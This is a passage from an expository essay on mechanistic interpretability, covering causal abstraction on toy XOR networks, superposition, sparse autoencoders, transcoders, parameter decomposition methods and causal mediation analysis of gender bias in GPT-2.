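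Omitting h₂ is defensible if the phenomenon is only that the output rises when one input comes on. But XOR covers all four inputs, so a mediation analysis of XOR has to cover them too. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a cause in a way that allows for this: one variable causes another if changing the first changes the second under *some* setting of the remaining variables. With x₁ held at 1, changing x₂ changes h₂, and with h₁ held at any value, changing h₂ changes y. So h₂ is on a causal path from x₂ to y, even though it mediates none of the effect of changing the input from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The two accounts agree about h₂ as long as they are explaining the same phenomenon.

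### Testing a simpler model

XOR is also "OR but not AND", which suggests a simple model of the network:

y = OR − AND

where AND is 1 when both inputs are on. The model gives the right output for every input, but so would any correct model of XOR. To find out whether the network works this way inside, we need to intervene on both and compare.

The usual tool is the *interchange intervention*, which runs a system on one input, the *base*, but sets a chosen internal variable to the value it has on another input, the *source*. The indirect effects in the table came from these interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same definition to symbolic programs and neural networks, so an experimenter can make matching interventions in both.

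Which swaps match depends on an *alignment*, which pairs each variable in the simple model with something in the network and gives a rule for translating the values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use alignments to define *causal abstraction*. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

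1. Intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the simple model's terms.
2. Translate the input and the intervention first, then run the simple model.

This is much stricter than matching the outputs on ordinary inputs, because the simple model must also predict what happens when someone interferes with the network.

In the XOR network, AND is easy to find because it equals h₂. No single unit equals OR, but h₁ − h₂ does, since it is 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs. OR is therefore a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of units. If we plot h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other, each unit corresponds to an axis, and the direction for OR is diagonal to both.

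If the base input is (0, 1) and AND takes its value from (1, 1), then in the simple model OR stays at 1 and AND becomes 1, so the predicted output is 0. The obvious matching experiment in the network sets h₂ to 1, its value on (1, 1). h₁ stays at 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1 and the prediction fails.

The fault is in the swap. Raising h₂ by 1 also lowers h₁ − h₂ by 1, which turns OR off. In the philosophers' term, the intervention was fat-handed. A clean swap takes three steps:

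1. Rewrite the hidden state (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0) as OR = 1, AND = 0.
2. Replace AND with its source value, 1.
3. Convert back, using h₁ = OR + AND and h₂ = AND. This gives (2, 1).

The output is then 2 − 2 = 0, as predicted.

The conversion in step 3 shows that we can *read* AND from h₂ alone, but we have to raise h₁ and h₂ together to *change* AND without changing OR. Reading OR takes both units, but we can change it without changing AND by adjusting only h₁. So even if a unit's value matches a concept, setting that unit may change other concepts too.

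Geiger and colleagues give the example of a two-unit network that computes AND from a weighted sum, where an output above zero counts as "true". Each unit mixes the two inputs, as if the pair had been rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose the input is (0, 1), but the first unit's value is replaced with the one it has when the input is (1, 1). If that unit represented the first input, the answer should change to "true", but the output is about −0.26, so the answer is still "false". After the units are rotated back, each coordinate equals one input, and swapping a coordinate's value changes the answer as expected.

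A rotation keeps the coordinates at right angles, but h₁ − h₂ and h₂ are not at right angles, so the XOR network needs a more general recoding. The version of the swap in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible linear recoding.

### A hidden state that no input produces

When the base is (0, 0) and the value of AND again comes from (1, 1), the simple model keeps OR at 0, sets AND to 1 and predicts an output of −1. The clean swap puts the network in the hidden state (1, 1), which gives the same output, 1 − 2 = −1.

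But no input produces that state, because if h₂ is 1, the inputs must add up to 2, and then h₁ is 2 as well. The state also makes no logical sense, since it stands for both inputs being on when neither is. It is the same state that the faulty swap reached from (0, 1). The network did exactly the same thing in both experiments, but the predictions differed, so one experiment counts against its alignment and the other counts in favour.

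States that no input produces are hard to avoid. The three values of h₁ and two values of h₂ make six combinations, and the inputs produce only three of them. Rewriting the layer as OR and AND still leaves four combinations, one of which never occurs.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that the output unit subtracts AND from OR, the impossible state is a fair test, because the equation for y holds for any hidden state. A claim about what normally happens in the network is riskier. In one of their constructed examples, they add the average difference between two classes to a hidden state, and the network's answer switches to the other class as expected. But in one of the two cases, the switch happens only because a unit that is silent for every natural input becomes active, so the network reaches the expected answer by a route it never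 normally uses.

A small change to the XOR network causes a similar problem. *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* presents the network with ReLU units in both layers, so y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂). The four ordinary outputs stay the same, but y can no longer be negative. The faulty swap from (0, 1) now gives 0, as "OR but not AND" predicts, although it still turns OR off. The opposite swap, with (1, 1) as the base and h₂ from (0, 1), reveals the mistake. The hidden state is (2, 0) and the output is 2, but "OR but not AND" predicts 1. One swap can match the prediction by accident, so the others are worth trying.

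### Two divisions of one layer

We can now describe the network as "count the inputs and subtract 2 if both are on" or as "OR minus AND". Both descriptions are correct for every input and every setting of the hidden layer, provided the swaps are clean. *Causal Abstraction* calls this kind of reversible recoding a *bijective translation* and treats the two models as equivalent descriptions of one causal set-up.

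The two descriptions are less equivalent for predicting what happens when a part breaks. Suppose h₂ fails and stays at 0. The first description immediately gives the right outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Someone using the second might conclude that AND is gone but OR remains, and so expect 0, 1, 1 and 1. The real output for (1, 1) is 2 because OR also depended on h₂. In Woodward's terms, the rules for the two units are modular, since each unit has its own incoming weights. The rules for OR and AND are not modular, because any change to h₂'s weights that alters AND also alters OR unless h₁ changes to compensate.

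This is a good reason to prefer the units as parts of this network. It also supports Bechtel's advice to find out what the parts do before deciding what the tasks are, since a programmer would naturally write XOR as "OR but not AND" and then look for an OR unit that doesn't exist. But the preference depends on these particular weights, and in another network OR and AND might each have a unit.

Units are also easier to find than directions because, as Mueller and colleagues note, researchers can check every unit in turn but need an added tool, such as a classifier, to find a useful direction. Causal tests may not narrow the choice much. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on XOR and found many incompatible explanations that passed the field's standard tests.

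### Different workings, same outputs

Another network computes XOR from differences:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  
y = g₁ + g₂

Here g₁ detects when only the first input is on, g₂ detects when only the second is on, and the output is their sum. The outputs are again 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| Input | Hidden state, counting network | Hidden state, difference network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
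| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The difference network has the same hidden state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). AND must be 0 on one of these inputs and 1 on the other, so no function of that layer, including any single unit or direction, can compute AND. "OR minus AND" therefore can't describe what the layer computes, although that formula gives the right output for every input. The counting network has the same hidden state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its hidden layer doesn't record which input was on.

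Both networks have the same arrows, from two inputs to two hidden units to one output. Listing their parts and activities distinguishes them, since one network counts and the other compares. Mediation also distinguishes them. When the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the counting network has effects of +2 and −2 that cancel, while neither hidden unit changes in the difference network. When the input goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), neither hidden unit changes in the counting network, but the difference network has effects of +1 through g₁ and −1 through g₂.

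An experimenter has to swap one hidden unit at a time to see this, because swapping the whole layer gives the source's output in either network. So the causal account works well here, but only after someone has divided the layer into variables.

### Detecting by multiplying

The last comparison uses the counting network again, with h₂ replaced by the product x₁x₂. On 0/1 inputs, the product has the same value as the original h₂, 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Every hidden state and output is therefore unchanged, and no interchange intervention on these hidden variables, with bases and sources drawn from the four inputs, gives different results in the two versions.

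The original unit and the product differ on fractional inputs. At (0.5, 0.9), the unit gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 and the product gives 0.45, so the network's outputs are 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. The difference between the unit and the product is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where the unit gives 0 and the product gives 0.25.

New Mechanists have a reason to call these different mechanisms even if the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, because one unit adds its inputs and applies a threshold, while the other multiplies them. But whether the mechanisms differ depends on how finely we describe the activity. Both units detect that both inputs are on, and at that level the mechanisms are the same. They differ one level down, where we describe how each unit does the detecting.

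On the mediation account, the two versions are the same for 0/1 inputs, as long as the graph contains only the inputs, the hidden units and the output. There are two ways to distinguish them. We could add the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1, which the multiplying unit doesn't compute, as a separate variable. Or we could allow fractional inputs and ask what would happen if the inputs were (0.5, 0.9), which has a different answer for each version. The simple model doesn't help with that question, because OR and AND are undefined at those inputs.

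Knowing the parts again helps in deciding what to test. Someone who knows that one unit applies a threshold and the other multiplies can work out that fractional inputs will distinguish them. Seeing every swap succeed would not, on its own, give anyone a reason to try such inputs.

How useful that is depends on what the explanation is for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, find it hard to see what more one could ask of a causal abstraction when the aim is to explain a single, exactly specified set of inputs and outputs. They add that people almost never have such a limited aim, because they usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs. The four inputs in this example are the whole task, but researchers can test a language model on only a small sample of its possible inputs, and an explanation that fits all of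 those may still be wrong about the next one.

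## Decomposing trained networks into parts

Each XOR network had only two hidden units, so its candidate parts were easy to list. Larger networks can have millions of units, and nobody knows beforehand which groups of them have a task that a person could describe. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that researchers can find such groups by decomposition, localization and recomposition, as biologists do. ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI".)

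### Taking apart a curve detector

Rabiza's main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which some neurons respond to curves. Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI worked out how these neurons do it:

1. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines, curves and colour contrasts.
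2. They followed the weights back from the curve neurons to the input. Simple edge filters feed detectors of lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors.
3. They considered a rival explanation, that the neurons detect a few particular curved objects. Artificial images ruled this out, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or not.
4. One of them set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design. It responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did.

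The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its description fits in a few sentences. The hand-built copy is good evidence for that description because it responds similarly to the original and the researchers had also read the connections from the circuit's weights. Similar responses alone would not be enough, as the two XOR networks showed.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) criticizes what it calls a *divide-and-conquer* strategy, in which researchers pick a separate tool for each situation. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's decisions and shows which features of the input mattered most. This can help someone choose between two classifiers, but it doesn't show how either one works or what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when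 someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. A study of CLIP's internals explained the mistake by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Kästner and Crook therefore recommend coordinated research, in which each result helps decide the next experiment and several methods test the same hypothesis. They accept that this takes much more time and money and may be worthwhile only where failures would be serious.

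Rabiza argues that a description of a neural network is a *mechanism sketch*, which leaves out the hardware but specifies what any suitable hardware must do. This is a reply to a strict New Mechanist, who might object that a network is only a mathematical function, with no physical neurons in the computer that runs it. A sketch seems enough to explain a classification, which would be the same on another computer.

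### Why a neuron is often the wrong part

The curve circuit was convenient because single neurons responded to curves, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others.

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to study this. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe a version that has to pass five input features through two hidden units and then reconstruct them:

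h = Wx  
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has a column in W that gives its direction in the hidden layer. When few features are active at a time, training can arrange the five directions as a regular pentagon.

An idealized pentagon, with directions of length 1 and b = −0.31, shows why this works. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the outputs before adding b are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the other two. Adding b and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. The network has identified the right feature, though the value is too low.

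The method fails if features 1 and 3 are both active. Their directions partly cancel, so both outputs fall to zero, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and has an output of 0.31. Of the three features, only the absent one has a nonzero output. Superposition is therefore useful only if such combinations are rare.

Neither hidden unit is a good part to decompose this network into. If direction 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit responds to all five features, so silencing it would disturb all of them. The five directions describe the network better, but researchers have to find them first.

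Superposition also complicates the connections between features. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, measured how these connections affect a trained transformer's error. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so looking only at the strongest ones could miss important circuits. Attention heads pose a similar problem because several can share one computation.

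### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for these directions by approximating each vector of activations a as a combination of directions from a learned list, or *dictionary*:

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction, and each fᵢ is zero or positive and measures how active that direction is. A common training objective is to minimize

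|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, which encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. A larger λ makes the combination sparser but less accurate. The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons.

Researchers call these directions "features", but they also use the word for what a direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend using philosophers' distinction between a representation's *vehicle*, the thing inside the network, and its *content*, what the vehicle stands for. An autoencoder finds candidate vehicles, but researchers still have to work out their content. Below, a *latent* means one unit of the autoencoder together with its direction.

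In 2023 Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 latents. Rabiza reports that some latents responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew. A human judge found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. Activating particular latents also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

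A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computes them. A *transcoder* addresses this by predicting the layer's output from its input, again with few active latents. This makes *circuit* analysis much simpler, because the latents of successive layers affect each other through weighted sums. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

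With either method, the list of parts depends on how many latents the researcher allows. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that this can happen even in a layer that only performs a linear map.

Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. The simplest description is "copy the input", but a transcoder could divide the plane into 100 directions, with one latent for each, and use only the latent nearest to each input. The error would be at most about 3 per cent of the input's length, compared with 38 per cent for eight directions. The transcoder therefore becomes more accurate with more latents while still using only one at a time, although the layer doesn't contain 100 separate operations.

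Braun and colleagues conclude that dictionaries do not seem to find *canonical* units, which wouldn't depend on such choices. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also cite work by Leask and others for the complaint that dictionaries leave the geometry of features unexplained, since a list of directions doesn't explain why some of them lie close together.

### A replacement that works differently

A transcoder can also predict a layer's outputs by a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

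yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two operations for each i. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated input p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder then learned an extra latent that detects p and outputs p. The original layer processes p like any other input, but the extra latent improves the transcoder's score because it replaces three active latents with one.

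The difference matters when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra latent adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), this gives the correct output. If the first input falls to 0.7, the layer outputs (0.7, 1, 1), but this latent alone gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A causal graph of the transcoder would wrongly show the second and third outputs depending on the first input. In Woodward's terms, the transcoder reproduces the layer's outputs but leads to wrong answers to what-if questions.

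Olah tried training the transcoder to also match the layer's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian would expose the false dependence. This removed the memorizing latent but left some other latents slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly, because superposition adds small dependences to it that an explanation should leave out.

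This preliminary experiment shows that a replacement can predict well and have readable latents without working like the original. It used an artificial layer, so it doesn't show how often transcoders for language models make the same mistake. Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can differ from the original network only to a limited extent because it has to match the network after every layer.

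Each latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* can write to several later layers at once. This lets the transcoder replace a computation that has several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same behaviour, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows on a small logical network whose workings are known. A researcher who traced the transcoder would then miss mediators that the network uses.

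### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides the network's own weights instead of training a replacement for a layer. If θ is the list of all the weights, the aim is to write

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each P is a *parameter component*, a list of numbers as long as θ. Components can overlap, so one weight can contribute to several of them. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. A single component could hold that fact, and removing it should make no difference on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

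Many sets of components add up to θ, so *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced, trains them to meet three requirements:

- *Faithfulness.* The components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality.* The method estimates how much each component contributes to the output for a given input, keeps only the top few, and trains those to reproduce the output.
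- *Simplicity.* A penalty discourages components from spanning more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

In the five-feature network, APD should find one component for each column of W. Its components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1, but were about 11 per cent too short. Ordinary matrix factorization could not have found them, because it gives at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

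A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions, each of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). APD found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. This changed the output little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but much more otherwise. Some components also carried part of a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

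APD is expensive because each component is as large as the network, and it works only if the researcher chooses the number of active components well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), from Bushnaq and colleagues, uses smaller pieces called *subcomponents*. Each one reads a single direction from a layer's input and writes a single direction to its output. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance* g for the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

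m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output has to stay the same anyway, and a penalty keeps the importance values low.

SPD's test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. In the counting XOR network, for example, the two hidden units cancel when both inputs are 1. Removing both units then leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both would count as important under SPD's test.

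The same test discourages feature splitting. If SPD divided the copying layer into 100 narrow pieces and marked only one as important, random strengths would switch on many of the others and spoil the output. In a similar experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a copying layer into the five-feature network. SPD could use 20 subcomponents for each matrix but found the expected five for the columns of W and two for the copying layer, while APD failed on this network.

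APD and SPD disagreed about the network with 50 neurons. APD had split the network's output weights into about 100 components, one for each function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that work together as one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand which was right. They favour SPD's answer because it reproduces the network more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a badly chosen setting. But when they made SPD's importance penalty too strong, it also split these weights into about 100 pieces. The number of parts can therefore depend on a setting even in a toy network, and researchers need some independent reason to prefer one result.

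### Parts of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, tests random combinations of strengths and also searches for the combination that does the most damage. It divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for any one token.

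The next table gives the model's prediction error with different subcomponents active. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same error.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
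| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

Late training improves the error only slightly, so the loss looks larger in percentages than in errors. Still, the important subcomponents alone don't reproduce everything the model learned. The decomposition also fails its strictest test. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the output still resembles the original model's, but after 160 steps it is completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search.

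The results on feature splitting are better. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the number allowed ranged from half to four times the original. For transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and a further check showed that the transcoders were splitting existing features, not finding new ones.

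VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy. But this comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer separately. When both were trained with the same objective, VPD no longer had this advantage, although it did better than transcoders when the test differed from the training objective. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

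The method is particularly useful for attention. One head in the model mostly attends to the previous token, but several others in its layer also attend to recent tokens, so treating each head as a separate part would miss that the heads share this behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to two subcomponents that span all the heads, one in the query weights and the other in the key weights. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing others in the same matrix had little effect, which confirmed its role.

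Other researchers have reduced the computation the method needs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that handle a chosen subset of the data. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, analyse a much larger language model, Qwen-3-8B. They decompose activations and weights together and tie each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, partly because parameter decompositions are "otherwise nonunique".

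### More than one correct division

Much of this research assumes that a network has one true set of parts, regardless of what researchers want to explain. On that assumption, feature splitting is a defect. Williams and colleagues question the assumption and defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientists often need several models of one system for different purposes. Biologists, for instance, study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating only one of these as real. Similarly, a small dictionary might work better for controlling outputs and a large one for detecting deception.

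The comparison with biology is imperfect, because a cell is part of an organism, while a latent for commas in legal documents represents a narrower category than a latent for commas, not a part of it. Dictionaries of different sizes therefore differ in abstraction, which Povich and Craver distinguish from levels of mechanism. But pluralism doesn't depend on levels of mechanism, since two descriptions at different degrees of abstraction can both be correct.

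A pluralist can still reject some decompositions. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the latent that memorized p fails on all three. Olah distinguishes failures of faithfulness, where the replacement uses the wrong mechanism, from failures of simplicity, where it describes the right mechanism in a clumsy way. A pluralist can accept some feature splitting as a choice of detail, but not a replacement that uses the wrong mechanism.

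For parameter decomposition, the stable number of subcomponents is some evidence that VPD finds real structure in the model. It doesn't establish that this structure is the only correct one, since in the toy experiments the strength of a penalty can also change the number of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling these parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

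### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for such parts. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, in which huge numbers of parts interact nonlinearly. Meteorologists study large-scale patterns instead of tracing molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same. They recommend *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

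Their other main argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for people to grasp without losing important details. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain it, they suggest, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation is therefore likely to leave out the rare cases that simple rules don't cover, which are often the dangerous ones.

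Critics also point to a poor record. In a 2020 study, some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of a network with random values. In 2021, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

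Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to reduce a system to its smallest parts. A pattern across many neurons can be a component if it contributes to the behaviour. Kästner and Crook therefore count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability. This reply answers the comparison with the weather well, since few researchers want to explain a model weight by weight. The disagreement is then partly about terminology, because both sides recommend research on distributed patterns.

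Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that individual components reveal little, because removing whole layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour intact. But this may only mean that the model has redundant parts, as a person has two kidneys. Kästner and Crook say that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only research can settle whether large networks are decomposable enough. The curve circuit and the attention subcomponents are encouraging, but the circuit is a small part of an image classifier and the subcomponents come from a very small language model.

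The argument about compression is harder to answer. Researchers can avoid part of it by explaining one behaviour at a time, since an explanation of how a model handles one token might need only a few hundred of its 10,000 subcomponents. But the model performed noticeably worse when it used only the important subcomponents, and an average error doesn't show which cases got worse. If those were mainly rare cases, the decomposition loses what Hendrycks and Hiscott say it will.

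### A proposed standard

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general standard for comparing decompositions. It describes a model by its *syntax*, which is a wiring diagram, and its *semantics*, which is the function that each box in the diagram computes. An interpretation describes each box in terms that people understand.

We can reach such a description directly from the box's place in the diagram, or by first working out the box's function and then describing that. The standard requires both methods to give the same description. In the counting XOR network, for example, we can't label h₂ "OR", because its function is AND.

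This requirement alone is too weak, because labelling every box "a mathematical function" would satisfy it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add *compositional faithfulness*, which requires that someone with only a box's description be able to reconstruct its function to within a chosen error tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, reconstructing every box and connecting them as the diagram shows recovers the behaviour of the whole model.

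Among the interpretations that pass, the best is the shortest. The idea comes from the *minimum description length* principle, which measures an explanation by adding two lengths:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the corrections and then minimize the length of the explanation. They find shorter explanations by rearranging the model into simpler parts without changing what it computes as a whole.

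This criterion gives a reason to reject the division of GPT-3 into four blocks of 24 layers each. A short label for a block wouldn't let anyone reconstruct what the block computes, and an adequate description would be enormous. The criterion therefore partly answers Franklin-Hall's question about what makes a way of dividing a system wrong. By the same criterion, "copy the input" is a better description of the copying layer than a list of 100 special cases.

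Researchers who use the standard still have to make choices. What counts as short depends on the reader, so Gauderis and colleagues substitute a measure they can calculate from the model. Researchers also choose the inputs on which to measure errors. If they use only the inputs the network normally receives, rearranging a model can produce the problem Olah found, because the memorizing transcoder was simpler on p and still gave the right output. Gauderis and colleagues also allow researchers to measure errors under interventions, which would expose the difference.

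## Searching trained networks for mediating variables

Researchers can explain one behaviour of a network without first dividing up the whole network. They change something inside it and measure whether the behaviour changes. Mueller and colleagues organize much of the field around this approach in a survey whose final version appeared in 2026. Researchers choose a type of mediator, such as neurons or attention heads, and search for the ones that affect the behaviour, to reduce the network's full causal graph to one small enough to serve as an explanation.

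### Measuring one mediator

The search needs a number m that measures the behaviour, such as how far the model prefers "is" to "are" as the next word. On input x, a mediator V has some value v. The experimenter keeps the input but sets V to another value v′. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as

IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

where "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside. If v′ is the value that V takes on a second input x′, this is Pearl's natural indirect effect of changing x to x′, with the opposite sign. Pearl subtracts the old result from the new one, and the formula does the reverse. (A diagram in the same survey uses Pearl's order, and so does everything below.) Researchers usually call this experiment *activation patching*, and it is the same operation as an interchange intervention.

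Many studies instead set V to zero, or to its average over many inputs. The result then usually isn't a natural indirect effect. Suppose a component adds 10 to m when the text is "The keys" and 12 when it is "The key". Starting from "The keys", the common replacements give different answers:

| New value of the component | Change in m |
|---|---|
| 12, its value for "The key" | +2 |
| 0 | −10 |
| 11, its average over the two texts | +1 |

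Only the first row gives the natural indirect effect. The second row mostly reflects what the component adds to m in both cases. If a component added 10 whatever the text, its natural indirect effect would be zero for every change of input, but removing it would still lower m by 10. Using the average gives half the natural indirect effect here, because the starting text is one of the two texts averaged. If m depends linearly on V, using the average gives the mean of the natural indirect effects over all the inputs averaged. If the dependence isn't linear, the result needn't correspond to any of those effects.

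Mueller and colleagues see a use for each kind of replacement. Swapping V's value between "key" and "keys" picks out components that respond to grammatical number, but it misses components that the task needs equally on both inputs. Replacing V with zero or an average finds more of the components the task needs, but also finds some that have nothing to do with grammar. For instance, disabling a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make the model worse at choosing "is" after "dog". Replacing V with zero has the further drawback that V may never be zero in normal use.

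Testing every mediator this way takes a separate run of the network for each. *Attribution patching* is a faster approximation. One forward and one backward pass give the slope of m with respect to every activation, and multiplying each slope by v′ − v estimates the effect of each swap. The estimate goes wrong if the slope changes between v and v′. For example, if m = ReLU(V − 1) and V goes from 0 to 3, m rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Methods that use *integrated gradients* average the slope between the two values. In this example the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

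### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave prompts such as "The nurse said that" to versions of GPT-2 and measured the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse, this was 3.1 per cent for "he" divided by 22.4 per cent for "she", or about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" rose to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

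The researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. To measure indirect effects, they kept the word "nurse" but gave chosen neurons at that word the values those neurons have for "man". Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. For attention heads, they used longer sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of the model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

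Vig and colleagues conclude that the bias is *sparse*, meaning that a few components account for most of it. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because many of the other heads reduced the effect. Ten heads that increase it could therefore match the full set's effect even if some of the remaining 134 matter but cancel each other out.

A second finding was that neurons work together. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing each neuron alone added up to only 4.0, whereas changing them all together had an effect of 112. The scale may explain part of this gap. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. Taking logarithms would turn this multiplication into addition and remove the apparent interaction, as rescaling did in the cholesterol example. Multiplication probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because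 on a single prompt, separate effects that add up to 4.0 can multiply to a combined effect of at most about 54. This comparison is rough, since both published figures are averages over very different prompts. Vig and colleagues also got similar results with several other measures.

The attention heads' separate effects, by contrast, added up to within about 11 per cent of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. Effects need not add up this way in a non-linear network, so this is an empirical finding about how these heads process these sentences.

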